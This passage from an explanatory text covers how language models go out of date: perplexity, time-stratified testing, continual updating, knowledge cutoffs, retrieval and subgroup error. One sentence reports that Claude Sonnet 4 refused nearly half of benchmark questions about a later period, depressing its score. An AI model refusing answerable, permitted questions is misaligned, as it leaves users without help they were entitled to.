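where p(wᵢ | earlier words) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely words.

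The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with a language that has only three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model, which gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, has a perplexity of (0.8⁴ × 0.1)^(−1/5) = 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". If usage changes and the next text is "blue blue blue blue red", the second model's perplexity rises to 6.6, more than twice the first model's.

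### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers have usually collected documents from many years, shuffled them and held some out for testing. This treats the documents as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but it does. An election produces many articles within a few weeks, and they share names, numbers and phrases. If a developer holds out two of 20 articles about one election, the training set still contains the other 18, but it contains no articles about the next election. A random split therefore measures how well the model predicts unseen text from a period that its training data already cover.

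Dependence among MNIST test images mainly made the error bars too narrow. Here the test documents depend on the training documents, which makes the estimate itself too optimistic. Overlap in time also makes it more likely that the training data contain copies of test documents. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared several ways of dividing data for a range of language tasks and found that random splits consistently overestimated performance on new samples, and that deliberately biased splits often did too.

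The alternative is time-stratified testing, in which the developer trains a model on documents up to some date and tests it on later ones.

### Two models, one set of test documents

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the usual practice overestimates performance. They used a public news collection called WMT, a much larger one called CustomNews, and scientific abstracts from arXiv. They drew 24,000 test documents from each collection, 1,000 for every month of 2018 and 2019.

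They then trained two models for each collection. The time-stratified model's training data ended in September 2017. For the control model, they gathered the same amount of data, working backwards from the end of 2019 and leaving out the test documents. Both models were Transformer-XL neural networks with 287 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The two models divided words into different pieces, so their perplexities per piece were not comparable. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore added up the log-probabilities of the pieces and calculated perplexity per whole word.

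| Collection | Control data from 2018–19 | Control perplexity | Time-stratified perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The largest gap, 16%, amounts to log₂(21.33/18.38), or about 0.21 bits per word. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the typical probability of the correct word was about 14% lower.

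These percentages show how much a test overstates a model's performance when the training and test periods overlap, not how fast models get worse over time. The control's training data included articles published after the ones it had to predict, which is impossible for a deployed model. The gap was larger where more of the control's training data came from the test period, and Lazaridou and colleagues give this as the reason the gap differed between collections.

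To find out whether predictions get worse as time passes, the researchers compared the two models month by month. The time-stratified model's perplexity alone could mislead, because some months have longer documents, which raise it. Suppose it rises from 20 in January to 22 in June. If the control's perplexity rises from 19 to 20.9 on the same documents, the ratio of the first model's perplexity to the control's stays at 1.05, and the June documents were harder to predict. If the control's perplexity stays at 19, the ratio rises from 1.05 to 1.16, which suggests that the first model's predictions are getting worse with age.

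The ratio rose over the two years in all three collections. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on earlier years. They also trained eleven models on equal amounts of data, with the end date of the training data moved back six months at a time to September 2012. Perplexity on the 2018–19 documents kept rising as the end date moved back. For German news, perplexity was 30.87, 15% higher than the control's 26.79.

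### Which words become harder to predict

Predictions worsened fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The time-stratified model did badly on the names of people whose place in politics changed during the test period, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo. Predictions of common nouns worsened more slowly, but common nouns are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. The topics of politics and sport changed faster than lifestyle.

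In CustomNews, about 27% of the distinct words in each test month had never occurred in the training period. Lazaridou and colleagues found 287 words that occurred at least 50 times in the test documents and were either absent from the training data or at least five times rarer there. These words had 87,636 mentions in total. They include "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning, and "Ardern", the name of a prime minister who took office in late 2017.

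On WMT, the time-stratified model had a perplexity of 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. Part of this difference arises because words that are rare in training are harder to predict, whenever the text was written. Comparing the time-stratified model with the control on the same words would have been more informative.

The new words also account for little of the total loss. They made up about 0.7% of the text, assuming the test articles were of average length for the collection. If they had been as easy to predict as the average word, the overall perplexity would have fallen only from 22.45 to about 22.2, still above the control's 21.11. A developer who looked only at overall perplexity could therefore miss that the model predicts the words that convey the news very poorly.

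A model can get some of the missing information from the text it is processing. At the first mention of a new word in an article, the perplexity was 695. At the second mention it was 76 if the first was still in the stretch of text the model could use. The model can copy a word from earlier text without any change to its parameters. If the first mention was no longer in that stretch, the perplexity at the second was 2,719. That is higher than for first mentions, so the articles in which this happened probably differed in other ways too.

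### Which kinds of shift these are

For a language model, the input is the preceding text and the label is the next word. An increase in articles about Brazilian politics would be covariate shift if the next word still depended on the preceding text in the same way. The model may do worse simply because it was trained on few such articles.

When a fact changes, it causes concept shift, meaning that the same input now has a different correct output. For example, the correct continuation of "The president of Brazil is" changed in January 2019. Training a model on more articles from before that date would only strengthen the old answer.

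New vocabulary is a loss of support, because the training distribution gave the new words no probability. A classifier for cats and dogs cannot output "fox", but most language models can output a new word such as "Novichok", though they usually give it a very low probability. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the models' vocabularies consist of word pieces, down to single letters, which can be combined into any new word. Pure label shift seems less common in text, because a word that becomes more frequent also tends to appear in new contexts.

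Perplexity combines all these effects. A higher loss on "Bolsonaro" could come from more coverage of Brazil, his change of office, or both, and the breakdown by type of word does not separate them. Reweighting old articles could help with a new mix of topics, but it can't supply facts or words those articles lack.

### A larger model

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a larger time-stratified model, with 448 million parameters, nearly 60% more than the smaller one. Its perplexity was about 5.5% lower, but its disadvantage relative to the control model grew over time at about the same rate, with no statistically significant difference for either news collection. By late 2019, the smaller control model outperformed the larger model, whose training data had ended two years earlier.

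This suggests that using a larger model lowers the whole curve without flattening it, which makes sense if the missing information was not in the training data. But the comparison covered only two small models, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the slopes were equal. It is also weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger, which may infer more from the preceding text.

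### Questions with and without the answer in the text

A higher perplexity does not by itself show that a model has become less useful. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore tested it on two kinds of questions. For the first test they wrote 438 questions of the form "Who is the prime minister of Canada in June 2019?", covering 22 offices in 11 countries. The model had to answer from its parameters alone. They trained eight models on WMT news, ending in each year from 2012 to 2019, and gave all of them practice on the same kind of question about 2011. Accuracy on questions about 2019 dropped substantially as the end of training moved further back. (The model trained up to 2019 did slightly worse than the one trained up to 2018, which the researchers attribute to noise in the dataset.)

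In the second test, each question came with a news article that contained the answer. Two models answered 10,000 questions from 2009, one trained on news up to the end of 2008 and the other on news up to the end of 2009. Both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

The contrast fits the results on repeated new words, since a model relies less on its old parameters when the text supplies the information. But the reading test covered a gap of only one year, while the test on officials covered gaps of up to seven, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the tasks.

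### Updating the model as new text arrives

A developer can retrain the model from scratch on newer text, but this is expensive, and the model ages again until the next retraining. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a cheaper method called dynamic evaluation. The model first predicts a document, and the researchers record its loss. They then adjust its parameters by a few small steps on that document before moving on to the next one:

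new parameters = old parameters − α · gradient of the loss on the document

The gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and α sets the step size. The model is scored on each document before training on it, so the score never benefits from that training.

Dynamic evaluation reduced perplexity from 22.45 to 22.17 on WMT and from 21.33 to 20.72 on CustomNews, closing about a fifth of the gap to the control in each case. On the abstracts it reduced perplexity from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38. Updating may not have removed all the effects of age, however. The updated model received extra training that the control did not, and the abstracts were by far the smallest collection, so more data of any date might have helped.

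The improvement was greatest for new words, whose perplexity on WMT fell from 110 to 66. Adjusting only the network's 198,000 bias terms, which are constants added at each layer, worked nearly as well as adjusting all of its parameters.

The updates caused forgetting. After updates through 2019, the model predicted text from its original training years less well than before, and the drop was larger for earlier years. On the two news collections, the updates slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The researchers had tuned the step size on three months of text and used it for two years, and they left open how to choose one that lets the model adapt quickly and remain stable.

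### Quarterly models of Twitter

These experiments used small models on news and abstracts, mostly over two years. Two other early studies extended them to tweets and to facts with dates. More recent work covers general web text. *TiC-LM* (2025) measures perplexity month by month, and Thomas and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained on a single year of web text do worse on later years than on earlier ones.

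In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a masked language model on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019 and updated it every three months with another 4.2 million. This kind of model fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. They measured its pseudo-perplexity by hiding each token in turn and applying the usual perplexity formula to the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. Context on both sides makes the task easier, so the values cannot be compared with those of Lazaridou and colleagues.

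The model updated to the first quarter of 2020 had a pseudo-perplexity of 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the last quarter of 2021, an increase of 13.7%. Across the models, the increase was almost 10% after one year. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of tweets is unlikely to explain these increases, because the model updated to the end of 2021 scored 4.47 on the early tweets and 4.46 on the late ones.

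The newer models had also been trained on more tweets. To separate the effects of quantity and recency, Loureiro and colleagues trained a model on twice the usual number of tweets from the third quarter of 2021, so that it had as much total data as the model updated through the fourth quarter. On fourth-quarter tweets, the ordinary third-quarter model scored 4.565, the one with extra tweets 4.534 and the fourth-quarter model 4.463. So roughly 30% of the improvement came from more data and 70% from newer data.

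For "I keep forgetting to bring a …", the model of early 2020 ranked "bag" first. The models of the next two quarters ranked "mask" first, and by the end of the year "bag" was first again. This looks like a temporary concept shift. Forgetting of older data was milder than in the experiments with dynamic evaluation. The final quarterly model still predicted tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the model from that time did, although a model trained on all the tweets at once did better still.

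### Adding the date to the input

Ordinary training data includes documents from different years that contradict each other. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019, and a model trained on text from both years without dates may spread its probability over both clubs. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put a prefix such as "year: 2012" before each training example. This turns part of the concept shift into covariate shift, because the same sentence with a different year is now a different input, but years after training are still outside the support of the training data.

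The researchers continued training the language model T5 on news from 2010 to 2018, then tested it on news from that period and from 2019–20. They trained one version on all the years together without dates, another as a separate model for each year, and a third on all the years with dates. The perplexities below measure only how well the models predicted names and dates hidden in news sentences. The F1 scores, here out of 100, are for TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in statements about facts that change, such as a player's club or the head of a government.

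| Training | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years, no dates | 11.68 | 14.37 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Separate model per year | 13.62 | 23.30 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| All years, with dates | 11.33 | 13.58 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Adding dates slightly reduced the increase in perplexity, from 23% to 20%. For 2019–20, the researchers used the most recent single-year model, from 2018, and its perplexity was much higher than that of a model trained on all nine years. A model trained only on recent data can therefore do worse if it has far less data to learn from. The true decline may be larger than the table shows, because T5's original training data included web text collected in April 2019.

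None of the models predicted facts that changed after 2018. Dates helped because the model given them more often kept the latest fact from its training period. Asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, it answered Jerome Powell, who had taken over in 2018, while the model without dates answered Janet Yellen, his predecessor. Its confidence also fell faster for facts that had changed before. This is useful for making a model decline questions whose answers may be out of date, though part of the evidence comes from only 86 hand-written queries.

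Training with dates also made models easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues trained the existing models further on a mixture of 2019 news and older news. The model without dates improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010–18, whereas the model with dates got only slightly worse on those years as long as new text made up no more than about 60% of the mixture. After 10,000 additional steps on equal parts old and new text, the model with dates performed as well as one retrained for 300,000 steps on all the years.

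## Do current language models still fall behind, and can updating prevent it?

The experiments above used small models on news, abstracts and tweets from before 2022. Developers now train much larger models on general web text, which mixes old pages with new ones. Studies from 2024 to 2026 show that these models still have little information about events after their training, but that changes in text over time don't always make a task harder.

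### Twelve years of web pages

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive that has collected web pages since 2007. Thomas and colleagues measured year-to-year changes in three training collections drawn from it, FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022). In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013 almost every year.

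They also turned the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how far each year's average was from the 2013 average. This distance grew nearly every year too. Within a single collection, it eventually became about as large as the 2013 distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, two collections that filter the same archive differently.

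Some of this drift comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. In 2017 it began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply that year than in any other. Because the 2017 crawl sampled the web differently, the change in subjects does not show that people had started writing about different things.

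Machine-written text is a second confound. In the two collections that extend past 2022, the probability that a text was machine-written, as estimated by an automatic detector, stayed flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. So did the frequency of phrases that language models overuse, such as "rich tapestry". Machine-written text may have accelerated the drift in recent years, but it can't explain changes that began long before. Changes in filtering also probably don't explain the drift, because the filters' quality scores stayed nearly constant in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline.

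### Models trained on a single year

To find out whether the drift affects prediction, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, using 8.2 billion tokens every time. They then tested every model on every year. Since text from some years is harder to predict, they compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

excess loss(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

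Here L(s, t) is the average loss per token of the model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. If the 2016 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2022 and the 2022 model has a loss of 3.00, the excess loss is 0.10, so the older model's perplexity is e^0.10 times as high, or about 10.5% higher. Like the control model of Lazaridou and colleagues, this comparison allows for some years' text being harder to predict, but it uses a separate control for each test year, trained on the same amount of text.

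In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly as the gap between them widened. It was also larger when a model predicted text from after its training year than from before it. A likely reason is that later crawls still contain old pages and discussions of past events, while earlier crawls contain nothing about future events. Loss of support therefore mainly affects forward prediction, which every deployed model has to do.

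These models are far smaller than current ones, and no developer would train on a single year of text. For a more realistic comparison, Thomas and colleagues also trained models on either all the text up to a given date or only the last five years of it. The five-year models usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints.

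Recency helped more consistently when labelled examples were scarce. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to identify the weakness behind a software vulnerability. Training only on labelled examples from the latest year, instead of the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

### Old test scores as forecasts

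Developers usually report a benchmark score as one average over examples of every age. Anyone who uses that average to choose a model for next year is treating it as a forecast. Suppose a model scores 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68% on examples from five successive years, then 70% on examples from the sixth. The five-year average of 64% is 6 points too low as a forecast for the sixth year, while the fifth-year score is only 2 points too low.

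Thomas and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with dated examples, on subjects such as patents, court decisions and medical research. They used 13 open models, six of which they also ran in a "thinking" mode that writes out its reasoning first, and counted these as 19 models. This is how far each forecast was from the next score, on average, in percentage points:

| Forecast | Next year's score | Next month's score |
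|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest score cut the error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. A month has fewer examples than a year, so its score varies more by chance. This is probably why exponential smoothing, which averages past scores but gives older ones less weight, did better on monthly data. The error from forecasting with a single old score rose steadily as the score's age increased from one month to 48, and the largest errors grew the most.

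An improvement of about one point will not matter for many purposes. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. There, using the latest month's score cut the average forecast error from 15.5 points to 8.5. Models may have seen solutions to the older problems in training, which would inflate their past scores. But using the latest score still cut the error by 39% when the researchers forecast only months after each model's training cutoff and based those forecasts only on scores from after the cutoff.

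Relying on old scores can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In a task that involved sorting preprints by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average past score in all 11 test years, but Qwen3 32B in thinking mode was the best model in ten of them. Across the benchmarks, using yearly forecasts that took time into account roughly halved the number of choices that scored more than two points below the best model.

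The latest monthly score, however, gave better forecasts than the long average but was worse for choosing between models. Much of its forecasting advantage came from errors that all the models shared. If next month's questions are harder for every model, accounting for this makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change the ranking.

These forecasts are simulations, because the models came out in 2024 and 2025 and most of the examples are older. A "forecast" for 2012 compares a recent model's scores on questions from 2011 and 2012. The results show that scores change gradually with the date of the examples, but they don't directly measure a deployed model going out of date.

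### When a later date makes a task easier

The same researchers tested two commercial models that OpenAI released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models' scores fell over time on SCIDOCA, where they had to match the gaps in a paragraph of a scientific paper to the works cited there, using the titles and abstracts of the candidates. But their scores rose on StreamingQA, where they had to answer questions from memory about news from 2007 to 2020.

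Neither trend shows a model falling behind after its training, because every example in both tests predates Sol's official knowledge cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists that cutoff, the date at which the developer says the model's knowledge ends, as 16 February 2026. Newer papers may cite more works, giving the model more candidates to choose from, and the web may cover news from 2020 more fully than news from 2007, but Thomas and colleagues did not test these explanations. They also found that Google's Gemma 3 was substantially better at spotting fake Reddit posts from 2019 than those from 2012, all of which also predate its cutoff.

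A language model's loss on new text can rise over time for some sources but not others. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured how well a range of open models predicted new text from several sources. The models' loss rose over time on BBC news but stayed flat on Wikipedia. In a sample of about 500 texts from each source, 92% of the BBC texts were about recent events, while 98% of the Wikipedia texts were about history. A recent article about an old subject may contain little that a model has not already read.

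On scientific preprints, the loss fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest, based only on the timing, that people had begun to write more like language models. If so, this was a real shift in the data that made prediction easier.

### Monthly updates compared with retraining

If a model does fall behind, the developer can train it on newer text. In *TiC-LM*, researchers at Apple and the University of Washington simulated eleven years of such updates. They divided Common Crawl into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained a model on them one at a time. The model had 3 billion parameters and started with 110 billion tokens from the first month. In the longer runs, it then trained on another 330 billion tokens, about 2.9 billion for each later month.

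The researchers compared updating on only the new month's text with replay, which mixes in text from earlier months to prevent forgetting. They tested replay with half of each update drawn from the new month, and with equal shares from every month so far. With equal shares, only 1% of the hundredth update is new text.

They used three versions of perplexity. For web pages and software documentation, they averaged over all tokens in the usual way. For Wikipedia, they counted only proper nouns, and separated passages that had changed since the previous version from unchanged ones. For questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they took the inverse of the probability the model gave to the accepted answer and averaged it over questions. A few very improbable answers can dominate this last measure, so the three aren't comparable.

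To allow for differences in difficulty, they subtracted the log-perplexity of a reference model trained on all the months together. A value of 0.1 in the next table means that a model's perplexity on web pages is about 10.5% higher than the reference model's, and a negative value means it is lower. The last row is for a series of seven models, each trained from scratch, at intervals of about two years.

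| Training | Total tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new text, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, with smaller steps in later updates | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

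Training only on new text gave the best result for the current month, but perplexity on earlier months was 8.5% higher than the reference model's. Using older text for half of the training data removed nearly all of this forgetting. When the update steps were also made smaller, the updated model roughly matched retraining on earlier months and did better on current and future ones, with 2.6 times less compute. Retraining was at a disadvantage on current text because its newest model could be almost two years old.

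However, the updated model was trained on 440 billion tokens in total, while the last retrained model had only 220 billion. When both had 220 billion, half replay without the smaller steps left an excess of 0.024 on earlier months, and on current and future months it was slightly worse than retraining. The saving therefore comes from reusing earlier training instead of repeating it for every new model. For the same number of tokens, a model trained from scratch on all the months was still better.

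None of the methods improved predictions of future months much. Perplexity on those months was 16% to 18% higher than for the reference model, which had trained on them. An updated model seems to go out of date about as fast as any other, so the benefit depends on continuing to update it.

The right amount of replay also depended on the subject. Mixing old and new text equally, instead of using only new text, reduced the excess on current documentation for NumPy, a software library from 1995, from 0.070 to 0.038. For PyTorch, a library released in 2016, it raised the excess from −0.002 to 0.119. Old crawls contain plenty of useful text about NumPy, but those that predate PyTorch contain nothing about it. Replay also improved results on mathematics questions but worsened them on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers.

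Models forgot facts less easily than web text in general. On the proper nouns in Wikipedia, models trained only on new text did about as well as those also retrained on older text (replay), even for passages that had not changed. Their performance on a given month's Wikipedia often peaked years after they had trained on that month's crawl, probably because later pages repeat the same facts.

### A single update to a finished model

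Developers who already have a trained model may want to update it only once. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested a single update on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They continued each model's training on 6 billion tokens from pages crawled between its cutoff and mid-2025, without deliberately adding older text. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and weights each possible answer equally, so that common answers don't dominate.

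Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain was 0.043. Five also improved on questions about earlier events, where the average gain across all six was 0.027. Each model's average accuracy on 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01 of its original value, though one model lost 0.06 on a test of common sense.

The researchers attribute the lack of overall forgetting mainly to overlap between the crawls. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in each crawl were new, and earlier crawls had already visited the rest. A developer who trains on a new crawl therefore replays old text without meaning to.

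Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of all questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 8.2% and 8.5%, so it lost slightly more correct answers than it gained. Across 191 comparisons with different models and settings, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained.

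Some of these losses may come from guessing rather than forgetting, although real models do not guess on every question. A model that guessed at random both times would go from right to wrong on about a quarter of true-or-false questions, and from wrong to right on another quarter, without learning or forgetting anything.

The gains may not all come from new facts either. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl in the training data, and five of the six models improved on these too, by an average of 0.028 across all six. This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the source articles. But they could not have read about those events at all, so part of the improvement on recent questions probably came from something else, such as better background knowledge or more skill with this kind of question.

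The researchers reported results for each model's best training settings, which tends to make the gains look larger. But three Qwen3 models also improved with settings not tuned for them.

This suggests less forgetting than *TiC-LM* found, where models trained only on new text did noticeably worse on old pages. Those crawls also contained repeated pages, but *TiC-LM* updated its models 113 times and measured how well they predicted every word. A single update covering about 16 months, tested with questions about facts, is a milder test. A developer can probably update a model once without replay, but doing so every month for years calls for more care.

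### What a knowledge cutoff leaves out

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge of a particular source may be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. To estimate it, they measured the model's perplexity on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month with the lowest perplexity.

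Three models trained on a public collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. But RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best matched versions from around 2019. FalconRW best matched versions from about January 2020, even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data.

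Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons why it is older overall than its latest document suggests. Recent crawls contain a lot of old material, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers also try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses versions of an article that differ slightly. If the data contains ten old copies of a page that list one football manager and a single new copy that lists another, the old answer appears ten times as often. The model is therefore partly out of date on the day it is released.

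A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different facts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two sizes of OLMo 2 on 18 recurring facts. Some answers were current as of the models' cutoff, around the end of 2023, but others were years older.

Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data, so researchers estimate a model's training cutoff from its answers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the quality of the answers. Li and colleagues did something similar with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about the Chinese and American economies. They place the cutoff at the first month in which accuracy has reached its later, lower level, which may be slightly after most of the model's knowledge ends.

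| Model | Official cutoff | Measured date | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Partial drop in February 2023, sharp drop in December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
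| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The early drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may mean that its developers added less text from after February 2023. But the model also refused to answer nearly half of the questions about the following period, and a refusal lowers its score even if it could have answered correctly. A model's cutoff has to be tested because the model's own answer about it can be wrong. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the measured date.

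*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The result for Sol seems to be an example, although resampling the questions gave dates as early as March. If a test of forecasting ability uses events from just after the stated cutoff, the model's training data may already cover them, so the release date is a safer limit.

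### How much recall drops

Some of the most recent models still have a marked drop in recall. Li and colleagues asked four models for the earnings per share of large American companies, giving them only the company's name and the quarter. Sol's answers were close enough to count as correct for 87% of results published before its measured decline began and 31% of those published after it ended. The researchers also put the questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether the later questions were harder. Adjusted for that model's results, Sol's drop was 47 percentage points and Luna's was 16. The adjusted drops for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B were only 1 and 3 points, which could easily be chance, but both had known much less than Sol to begin with.

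The models also had to forecast earnings from financial reports available at the time. Errors were larger in the later period, but they rose about as much for Qwen2.5-72B as for the newer models, so there was no clear sign that the newer models did worse because their training data ended before that period. Lazaridou and colleagues had found something similar with much smaller models, whose age mattered less when the text supplied the answer.

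A drop in scores after the cutoff can mean that the earlier scores were inflated. When the four models ranked American stocks and funds by expected return, their results relative to Qwen2.5-72B fell significantly after the measured cutoff date. For earlier dates, the models may have been recalling from their training data which prices rose. If so, the later scores are a better measure of how well they can predict.

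### What search can and cannot supply

Many current systems search for documents and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This supplies new facts without changing the model's parameters. It works only if the system searches when it needs to, finds the right version of the facts and uses it correctly.

The first of these conditions can fail because many questions do not mention time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers required action. The model's answer relied on older American standards and did not mention that a European Union rule from February 2024 had made that level the limit. They point out that even a model with access to search may not recognise that such a question depends on recent information.

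Search engines can also return the wrong version of a document. If a company changes the time limit in its returns policy from 30 days to 60, a search based on similarity of meaning will rate the two versions almost equally, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains. The paper cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions and correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

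Always preferring the newest document works poorly. In experiments with *Chronofy* (2026), a retrieval system that learns how quickly information goes out of date, this rule did worse than learned weights every time. The best weights discounted old documents steeply for political events and not at all for stable medical diagnoses. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting by date can put irrelevant new statements ahead of relevant older ones, and that a model told to prefer recent statements can still pick the wrong value.

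Poor retrieval may be worse than none. In *TEMPO* (2026), Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 on difficult questions involving time without any documents. Every retrieval method tested lowered the score, by up to 3.5 points. Giving the model the correct documents raised it to 80.5. The researchers suspect that documents covering only part of the relevant period misled the model. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about newer systems that can search several times and compare the results.

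Retrieval also may not fully remove the effect of time. According to Öncel and colleagues, Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that models' accuracy on daily news questions declined between 2020 and 2024, fell faster after the cutoff, and kept declining when the models could use retrieved articles. The models had to predict events from earlier news, so even a perfect search could not have supplied the answers.

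## Why can a model that is accurate on average fail some groups?

A benchmark score averages over different kinds of people and situations, as well as over older and newer examples. A model can be right 96% of the time overall and still be wrong about 40% of patients in some group, even if the deployment data has exactly the same distribution as the training data.

### The average as a weighted sum

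Let α_g be the share of cases that belong to group g, and R_g the model's risk within that group. Then

average risk = Σ α_g · R_g

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose 95% of cases belong to a group with a 2% error rate and the other 5% to a group with a 40% error rate. The average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. If the model moves to a place where the two groups are the same size, this subpopulation shift raises the average error to 21%.

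But the model's error rate on the smaller group was 40% all along, so a gap between subpopulations can harm people before any shift occurs. A held-out test would have correctly estimated the average error at 3.9% without showing this gap.

Even a developer who looks at the groups separately may have trouble measuring the gap. A test set of 1,000 cases would contain only about 50 from the smaller group. The 95% interval for the overall error would be about 3.9% ± 1.2 points, but for the smaller group it would be 40% ± 14 points.

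A model's overall error is the average of its errors on each group, weighted by group size, so it can't exceed the error on the worst group, whatever the groups' future proportions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore protect a model against unknown proportions by training it to do well on its worst group. This works only if the data within each group stay the same, which may not be true at a new hospital.

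### Why minimizing average error favours shortcuts

To study shortcuts, Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images but wrong on all 240 images in the two small groups. Suppose another rule used only the bird and was right 94% of the time in every group. Training that minimizes average error would select the background rule, because its error is 5% instead of 6%.

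A neural network can combine both clues, but it still has a reason to rely on the background. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | core, a) = [P(core | y)/P(core)] · [P(a | y, core)/P(a | core)] · P(y)

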